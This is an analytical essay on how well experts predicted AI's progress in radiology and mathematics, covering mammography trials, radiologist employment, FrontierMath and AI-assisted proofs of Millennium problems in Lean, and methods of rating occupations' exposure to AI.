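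A German study was larger but less rigorous, because radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from 2021 to 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. More than half of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and some cancers of that type never become dangerous.

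Radiologists still read every scan in both studies, so neither tests Hinton's claim that AI would outperform them. Eisemann and colleagues came closer by calculating what would have happened if nobody had looked at the 57% of scans that the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back for more tests.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared AI alone with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 past Danish scans. When the AI was set to raise as many false alarms as the radiologists, it caught 1,273 of 2,033 cancers and they caught 1,291. The AI missed more of the cancers that screening had found at the time than the radiologists did, but it caught 117 of those that surfaced later, while they caught 39.

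AI looks stronger against radiologists on test sets than on scans from real screening programmes. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on test sets, but reports that AI and radiologists were about equal on the screening scans. The radiologists' test results may be misleading. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers that found essentially no relationship between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy on actual patients.

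Hinton was therefore roughly right about mammograms by his later deadline, if "better" means that AI alone does about as well as one radiologist and the two together do better. The evidence is thinner for most other scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult cases of several kinds, the sort that Langlotz had in mind. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best general-purpose chatbot, GPT-5, 30%. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so the 30% figure is out of date.

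### More radiologists, with more to read

The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the number at the Mayo Clinic, where Erickson worked, rose by 55% to 400. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025.

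Mousa puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that time, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a later survey that puts 2025 pay at $571,000. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) confirms that radiologists were still in demand in November, though the shortage of 600 people it reports in the San Francisco Bay Area is of the technologists who take the images.

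These figures don't show that AI had no effect on jobs. Americans have aged and more of them have health insurance, so without AI there might have been even more vacancies.

Hospitals have bought AI without relying on it heavily. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. Yet only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, according to a 2024 estimate, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a 2026 opinion piece, puts the share in the US at about half. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those who had started trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

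| Prediction | Who and when | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads scans better than radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | About right for mammograms by 2026, unproven for most scans |
| There is no need to train more radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | At once | Wrong so far |
| AI writes reports on mammograms and chest X-rays | Erickson, 2016 and 2017 | 2021, then 2020 | Partly right: software drafts reports, but doctors remain responsible |
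| AI's success with photographs won't carry over to scans | Siegel, 2016 | None | Wrong |
| There will be more radiologists, not fewer | Siegel, 2016 | 2036 | On course |
| The FDA can't clear hundreds of AI tools | Siegel, 2017 | About 2037 | Wrong for tools that assist doctors, right so far for those that replace them |
| Radiologists who use AI replace those who don't | Langlotz, 2019 | None | No sign of it during a shortage |

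Erickson made the best predictions overall. He expected AI to read images well and to make radiologists' work more interesting instead of ending it. He and Siegel both knew radiology and machine learning, but they still disagreed about how quickly AI would improve.

### Why the profession did not shrink

In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on other tasks, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Suppose AI cut all their reading by 44%, as in the Swedish trial. That is a generous assumption, because the trial saved time by dropping a second reader, and most scans only ever have one. A radiologist with the 2012 schedule would save about 16% of the working week (0.44 × 0.36). If the other duties grew in proportion to the number of scans, 19% more scans would fill that time. American radiologists' caseloads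 rose by more than that, 25%, between 2018 and early 2025.

A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. These radiologists are more exposed to AI, and the 2012 average may no longer hold.

Radiologists were well placed to know about these duties, and they said so at the time. In the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist John Mongan says that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Hinton has since confirmed this in a Big Technology interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job just interpreting scans.

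They also foresaw the legal obstacles. Siegel asked in 2016 whom a patient would sue if a computer made a mistake. Malpractice insurers now often cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and developers need new approval each time they retrain a model. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation.

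Some of these barriers could fall. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace many radiologists. The AuntMinnie piece argues against his view but reports that hospital leaders cite better results in mammography. The German calculation gives his claim some support, but only for mammography. To the extent that rules have protected radiologists' jobs, their forecast was right about the law rather than about the limits of AI.

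Langlotz's doubt about other hospitals was also justified. Mousa reports that a tool's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital it wasn't trained on, because scanners, settings and patients differ. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. AI researchers also knew about this type of failure, but radiologists knew which differences they would encounter at work.

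Even accurate tools don't always save time. Langlotz says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check every spot it marks.

Predicting the growth in demand for scans called for expertise in economics. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, but nobody lost a job. In the US, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as doctors ordered scans that had once been too slow to be useful. Radiologists had lived through this, but their replies to Hinton relied mainly on AI's weaknesses and their other duties, although Langlotz did mention that banks employed more tellers after installing cash machines.

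Economists did not predict the boom either. Gans and his co-authors discussed Hinton's claim in their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that people would keep, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

### Does Hinton's revision rescue the forecast?

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) reproduces that part of the Times article, by Steve Lohr. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds his new prediction, that a combination of AI and a radiologist will interpret most medical images. Hainc, Langlotz and Erickson had said something similar years before.

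The revision helps with the claim about reading images. If AI reads most kinds of scan better than radiologists by the early 2030s, Hinton will have been off by several years but closer than Siegel, who thought it might take a century to build the algorithms needed to replace radiologists. But almost everyone already agreed that AI would get better at reading scans. Siegel himself accepted in 2017 that computers would reliably recognise normal screening scans and write good preliminary reports. Hinton differed in how soon he expected AI to overtake radiologists, and he has changed that estimate more than once. In 2023 he allowed another 10 or 15 years, and in a talk summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* he said he had been off by a factor of about three, which would turn his original five years into 15 and give a date of 2031.

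The revision doesn't justify the advice. Both "stop training radiologists" and "we've got plenty of radiologists already" were about people, not image analysis. The advice also began with "now", so timing was central to it. Hinton went further in the 2026 interview and called it a bad prediction, because cheaper reading leads to more scans and because he hadn't known what radiologists do. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

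### What radiology signals about other jobs

Many people treated radiology as a canary in a coal mine, an early warning for other professions. Gans points out that a live canary is more informative than a dead one, because a canary can die for reasons other than gas, but if it lives, the air is probably safe. A collapse in radiology would therefore not have proved that other jobs were doomed. Radiology seemed unusually exposed to AI and is thriving, so he thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers, though he calls the signal imperfect.

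Radiology can serve as an early warning for other professions only if they work under similar conditions. Licensing, insurers and payment rules require a doctor in radiology, and demand for radiologists' work grows as it gets cheaper. Programmers and translators have few of these legal protections. Hinton expects AI to replace everyone in call centres because making calls cheaper would not create much more demand for them. Mousa notes that machines already make 94% of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

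This evidence also comes from past tools, most of which look for one condition in one type of scan. That radiologists kept their jobs alongside those tools is weaker evidence about an AI that could read any scan, consult the patient's records and discuss the result with another doctor. Mousa limits her lesson to the first years after AI starts to do well on a profession's tests.

### What the advice cost

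Some students took Hinton seriously. A radiology trainee writing in The New Republic in 2024 knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Siegel warned in 2016 that the hype could hurt recruitment, and by 2017 he had received dozens of messages from worried students and doctors.

The predictions' effect on the number of radiologists is harder to establish. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that radiology fell from the most attractive specialty for new French trainees in 2012 to seventh in 2017, and links the decline to publicity about AI. But the comparison starts four years before Hinton spoke, so much of the decline could have happened before then or had other causes. The predictions may have affected who became a radiologist more than the total number. In the US, radiology remains one of the most competitive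 specialties, so other applicants probably took most of the places that discouraged students gave up.

Governments and hospitals would have done far more damage if they had followed the advice themselves. If the US had closed even 1,000 training places a year from 2017 to 2021, its existing shortage of radiologists would now be worse by up to 5,000, and training replacements from the start of medical school would take about a decade.

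## Who was right about AI in mathematics?

AI's abilities are easier to judge in mathematics than in medicine, where doctors can still argue about whether software reads scans better than they do, because a proof is either correct or it isn't. In 2026 AI settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Few people on either side had expected this so soon, and the predictions of some of the world's best-known mathematicians were off by years.

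### A test that its makers expected to last

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred new problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each has an answer, such as a very large number, that a program can check and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems.

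They also published comments from two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who had looked at some of the harder problems. Timothy Gowers had "no idea how to solve" the ones he saw. Terence Tao thought that, in the near term, solving them without a real expert in the area would take something like a graduate student from a related field, working with AI and algebra software. AI World quotes his prediction that the problems would "resist AIs for several years".

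Epoch AI added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, to its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025. According to the Chinese technology writer henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI said on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, thought some of the benchmark's problems might remain unsolved by AI for 50 years.

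FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems remained hard for AI models for 14 months. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, including the only one that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had not expected this either, and at one point put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at 4%.

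Tao and Gowers were judging how hard the problems are for people, and they were probably right about that. They had much less evidence about how fast models would improve, as did the virologists who underestimated AI on a test in their own field. Mathematicians who tried the newest models saw clearer signs of that progress. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty outstanding students and specialists, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to solve 23 of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team, though not the teams' combined score. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that thirty leading mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley in spring 2025 setting problems for a similar model and were stunned by its answers.

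### Bets and probabilities

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, often criticises hype about AI. In March 2025 he publicly bet Tamay Besiroglu, one of FrontierMath's creators, that by March 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Under the terms set out in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt judges the result. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, so he would profit on average only if AI's chance of success was below 25%.

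That July, after AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later. Litt had a good reason for his doubts, since Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while serious research takes months or years. The Olympiad result was therefore weak evidence that AI could do research, but it was not evidence that AI was far from doing so. Litt himself acknowledged that the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome.

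Litt changed his mind quickly. AI did better than he had expected on First Proof, a test of ten research problems. It seems to have at least partly solved as many as eight, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quoted him as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet."

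In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, considered a harder test, the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians have since solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of these problems by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For 2030, the medians were about 20% among both experts and superforecasters.

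On September 8, Willison (2026) reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved that problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to the journalist Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem.

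The panel's members may still receive good scores, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at only 2% for this reason, but gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A forecaster who foresaw the 2026 proofs but overlooked the rule will do worse on the 2027 question than one who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics. The Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, so the rule may also have lowered the forecasts for 2030, but it can't explain much of the caution about 2040.

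| Prediction | Who and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath's research-level problems will resist AI for several years | Tao, 2024 | AI solved nearly all of a harder set within 22 months |
| AI may need decades for some Tier 4 problems | Epoch AI, 2025 | AI had solved each remaining problem at least once after 14 months |
| AI is very unlikely to do research unassisted within three or four years | Tao, around 2024 | An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 |
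| AI will overtake mathematicians at research in about ten years | Borcherds, around 2024 | Undecided |
| DeepMind may be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem | Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, early 2025 | OpenAI solved one after about 20 months |
| 60% chance of AI help with a Millennium problem by 2040 | Median expert on the panel, 2025 | AI solved one about a year later |
| An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | Tao, not long before the proof | November 2026 |

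Tao's forecast about unassisted research was partly right. The model disproved the unit distance conjecture on its own, but Paul Erdős had supplied the question in 1946, when he made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Riemann proof came from the kind of collaboration Tao expected. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

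Among the mathematicians, Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, came closest to predicting the general course of events. In interviews Epoch AI published around the time of FrontierMath's launch, he recalled strong chess players telling him that computers would soon stop improving because they didn't understand the game. He expected no such limit in mathematics, and thought AI was already close to being able to translate much of human mathematics into a form computers can check. It is too early to judge his ten-year forecast. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the best model scored 6 out of 10 in a new round of First Proof, below the level of top mathematicians. None of the four mathematicians Epoch AI interviewed had predicted anything like the 2026 results so soon.

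Hassabis was off by only a few months, although the solution came from a rival company. His forecast is the only one in the table from the head of an AI company, and he had an interest in making it. One good guess doesn't show that executives forecast AI's progress in mathematics better than mathematicians do. Epoch AI and the panel's computer scientists knew AI well, and most of them were also too cautious.

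### Where OpenAI was wrong

AI companies can also be wrong about what their models have already done. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a public list of the problems Erdős posed, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

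Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is not the same as solving the problems. Bloom could see the mistake at once because he had decided what "open" meant. His correction was about GPT-5 in October 2025 and did not establish a limit on AI in general. By January 2026, AI had solved several previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of a benchmark of open problems. Williams reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event that mathematicians now call "The Drop".

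### Errors in 42% of the problems

Mathematicians make mistakes too, and in FrontierMath's case AI helped find them. At launch, Besiroglu and his co-authors said that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. The next day, Jason Rute asked on a forum how sure the makers were that the answers were correct (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2024). OpenAI later found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for others. By May 2026 this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and mathematicians then reviewed the problems themselves.

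Epoch AI's corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out on June 12. It lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. That is about eight times the rate the first reviewers found. They may have missed so much because it is easier to follow a colleague's solution and agree with it than to spend days solving the problem from scratch.

Errors like these can make AI look worse than it is, because a model that gives the right answer loses the point if the answer key is wrong. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If the key was wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a best score of 38% on the old version, so some of the later rise came from correcting the test.

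OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, so outsiders have reason to suspect its models' scores. Epoch AI can check this by comparing a model's score on those problems with its score on problems kept from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have. The difference could be chance, but cheating would be expected to produce the opposite result.

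### How a computer checks a proof

FrontierMath tests whether a model gets the right answer, which it can sometimes do without a proof. To establish a theorem, somebody has to check every step of the proof. When Tier 4 came out, models had collectively solved three of its problems, but the solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified.

Lean, a programming language that its developers began in 2013, lets a computer do this. Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. Then:

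n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

The person writing the proof tells Lean that n² is odd because it equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, and Lean checks the algebra. If they write 2k² + k instead of 2k² + 2k, Lean rejects the proof. Longer proofs work the same way, with each step relying only on definitions, the rules of logic and results Lean has already checked. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), says this checking addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics.

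Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several checking programs, and the organisation that develops Lean had endorsed it. As Williams points out, the proof could be wrong only if all those programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. It therefore mattered little that no one could read the whole proof, or that Anthropic, which sells Claude, had an obvious interest in its being correct. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. They were still working through it after Alpöge's had passed.

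Putting a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. The model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, because it relied on a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that requires models to settle open problems with proofs written in Lean. Bloom picked 68 problems that he considered important and difficult, and each model had $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none. Astra raised its total to five with more attempts and larger budgets, which cost over $220,000 in all. These results probably understate how many of the problems Astra could solve without Lean, but they also show that AI still fails on most problems of this quality.

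### What is left for mathematicians to judge

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one people care about. Yates (2026) made this point about the Riemann proof on the day of the announcement, in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The mathematicians Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's main library, so experts could compare the proof's statement with one that wasn't written to suit a particular proof.

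An earlier supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how this can go wrong. Its author admits in the Lean Zulip chat archive that he had not understood how Lean handles values for which a function is undefined. Lean counts 1 divided by 0 as 0, for example, so a formula can mean something its author never intended. Lean also lets people assume a step without proving it. A file can therefore run without errors and prove nothing of interest, so reviewers have to read the definitions and list the assumptions. Both are usually a tiny part of the file.

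Lean also can't check whether a result is new. It would have accepted a correct proof of any of the ten problems GPT-5 looked up, however old the solution was. The originality of the methods matters too. After First Proof's second round, Scientific American quoted a mathematician who said of the AI's work, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism."

Mathematicians should also decide whether a result matters, though they don't always agree. Bloom chose about a tenth of the Erdős problems still open, and Epoch AI calls the choice highly subjective. Tao has said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody can yet say whether Alpöge's proof contains either. When he tried to make it readable, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according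 to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). The blog Computational Complexity (2026) had noted in September that mathematicians were using Lean to claim theorems before writing explanations of them.

Litt now makes a similar distinction in Li and Litt (2026), *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*. He accepts that the unit distance result is impressive but says models still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI largely agrees, telling The Washington Post (2026) that the models "don't have broader agendas". An outsider has good reason to believe them, at least about the models of 2026, because an OpenAI employee and a sceptical mathematician are describing the same weakness.

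None of this shows what will happen to mathematicians' jobs. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work in the near future. Mathematicians' record of predicting AI's progress is a reason not to rely heavily on that optimism.

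### Which other professions have such a check?

Programmers come closest to mathematicians in being able to have a computer check their work. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* lists software and hardware verification among Lean's uses. A bank could write a formal rule that no customer can see another customer's account, and a computer could check a proof that the bank's program obeys it. The bank would then not need to trust whoever wrote the program, human or AI. But somebody has to think of the rule first. The maintainers who rejected working code from AI often objected to bad design, which is much harder to define in a formal rule.

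Other professions can check parts of their work by computer. An accountant's software can confirm that the books balance, but not that the invoices are genuine. A law firm can confirm that every case in a brief exists and that the quotations match, but the argument may still be bad. Translators can check that a company's name stays the same throughout an article, but they have to use judgment to decide whether the translation is faithful and reads well.

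Radiologists have a different kind of check, the biopsy, which can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, whatever the radiologist or the software thought. But the result takes days, and doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose scans already look suspicious. If the radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, it may go undetected until the patient becomes ill.

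## Who should rate which occupations AI can do?

Most occupations have no decisive test of what AI can do in them, such as a computer-checked proof or a biopsy, and no labour ministry could test AI on every task in the economy, so ministries deciding whom to retrain rely on ratings. Somebody reads a list of an occupation's tasks and judges which ones AI could do or speed up. The share of tasks that qualify is the occupation's exposure. According to a 2022 article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), highly publicised claims of this kind led to congressional hearings and government reports. Local bodies use ratings too. For example, Butler Community College's *Jobs Automation Risk Index* ranks occupations in ten Kansas counties, based partly on work that two Oxford researchers published in 2013.

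### Seventy labels

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) relied on experts in machine learning to judge occupations from written descriptions. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They chose only occupations they felt sure about, and labelled each one 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. According to a case study for the REF, Britain's national evaluation of university research, the ratings were built on Osborne's expertise in machine learning.

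A statistical model then extended the labels to 702 occupations. Its inputs were nine O\*NET measures of things that machines did badly in 2013. Three covered dexterity and cramped workplaces, two covered creativity, and four covered dealing with people, such as persuading or caring for them. The model learned which scores went with a label of 1 and gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk and made up 47% of American jobs.

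Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labels and predicting the other half. It would rank an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled not automatable about 89% of the time. That shows the labels were consistent, but not that they were right. If the raters shared a mistaken belief about what computers would find hard, the model would learn the mistake and apply it to the other 632 occupations.

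They may well have shared one. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to resist automation for the next decade or two, gave mathematicians as an example of creative workers, and found that well-paid, well-educated people faced the least risk. Ten years later, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) found that exposure to language models tended to rise with pay. The two studies asked different questions, so their opposite findings don't prove an error. But AI's mathematical results in 2026 have weakened the reason for thinking mathematicians' work was safe, even though mathematicians still have jobs.

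The estimates depended on the method as well as the raters. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a later approach that put only 10% of American jobs at high risk in 2012.

### Would AI halve the time?

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked something more modest than whether a machine could take over a whole occupation. Their raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time that a person needs for a task, with no loss of quality:

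- **No exposure (score 0):** it could not.
- **Direct exposure (score 1):** a chatbot alone could.
- **Exposure with extra software (score 0.5):** a chatbot alone could not, but software built on the model could.

Eloundou and colleagues rated the activities that clearly needed physical work. People with experience reviewing GPT models' answers for OpenAI rated most of the others. Eloundou and colleagues concede that these reviewers did not come from a diverse range of occupations, and that good labels require people who do the work or know it in depth. The raters often didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques across a counter and an online merchant who emails a confirmation.

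GPT-4 applied a similar rubric separately. It agreed with the human raters on 80.8% of tasks about direct exposure and on 82.1% about exposure of either kind. The first figure is much weaker evidence of agreement. The people marked 15% of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 marked 14%, so labels assigned at random at those rates would still match on about 75% of tasks, mostly because both would be no. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.23. For exposure of either kind, chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.64. The people and GPT-4 therefore had similar ideas about where AI might eventually help, but very different ones about where a chatbot could already help on its own. Even the higher kappa somewhat overstates how well GPT-4 matched the human raters, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions to increase its agreement with their own labels.

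GPT-4 scored tasks slightly higher on average than the human raters did (0.35 against 0.31), but gave lower scores to the most exposed occupations. The difficult cases included negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits; counselling, where rules or customs call for a human; and making reservations, which older software can already do.

The results depended far more on what raters were asked than on who they were. According to the human raters, 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to AI with only existing language and coding abilities. When other kinds of AI and extra software were included, the figure rose to as much as 49%. A minister who hears either number needs to know which software the raters assumed.

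People can assign Frey and Osborne's labels or apply this rubric without watching an AI attempt the task. GDPval has professionals compare finished work, but it covers 44 occupations, while O\*NET covers about a thousand. Practitioners could also improve the ratings without judging AI, by reporting how much of their week each task takes. Eloundou and colleagues tried using O\*NET's measure of task importance and found that it changed little overall, but they acknowledge that ignoring importance produces odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

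### When workers and specialists rate the same task

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, began by surveying 1,640 employed people in Poland for *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). Each person rated 35 tasks from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, which produces text, images or speech.

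The respondents also had less expertise in the tasks than "a survey of workers" suggests. The researchers drew each person's tasks from one of nine broad groups of occupations, so a lawyer might have rated an actor's work. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar.

Labour-market specialists from the ILO and Polish public bodies then reviewed 608 of the 2,861 tasks. The ILO didn't require them to know how to build AI, because it thought technologists tend to overstate what technology can do in workplaces. The specialists saw the workers' average before giving their own scores, which probably pulled their scores toward it. Finally, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini read both scores and proposed a third. The table shows some of the largest revisions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

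| Task | Workers | Specialists | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding by various methods | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game, including dealing and payouts | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Installing robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of children's classes | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Organising activities for different age groups | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

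The specialists consistently lowered the scores for manual work. For clerical and professional work, they raised many scores and lowered others. The specialists were surely right that a chatbot can't weld, but the workers' answer is more reasonable than it looks. The survey asked how far "artificial intelligence" could automate each task, and only the introduction and the scale's labels made clear that this meant generative AI. A worker who pictured a welding robot would have been right that it can weld, but would have misunderstood the question.

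The two AI models adopted the specialists' score for welding and budgeting, and moved more than halfway towards it in the other four. The models' proposed scores had a correlation of 0.96. This is weaker support than it sounds because both models were given the same two scores and were probably trained on much of the same text.

Other researchers have also preferred a model's labels to people's. In *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025), GPT-4o and 24 people classified tasks. They agreed on whether the work was predictable for 66% of tasks and on whether it was collaborative for 79%. Three of the authors then settled the disputed cases, siding with GPT-4o about 81% of the time on both questions, but only 52% of the time on whether a task was mental or physical. The authors were not neutral judges, because they wanted to use GPT-4o's labels for the rest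 of their data.

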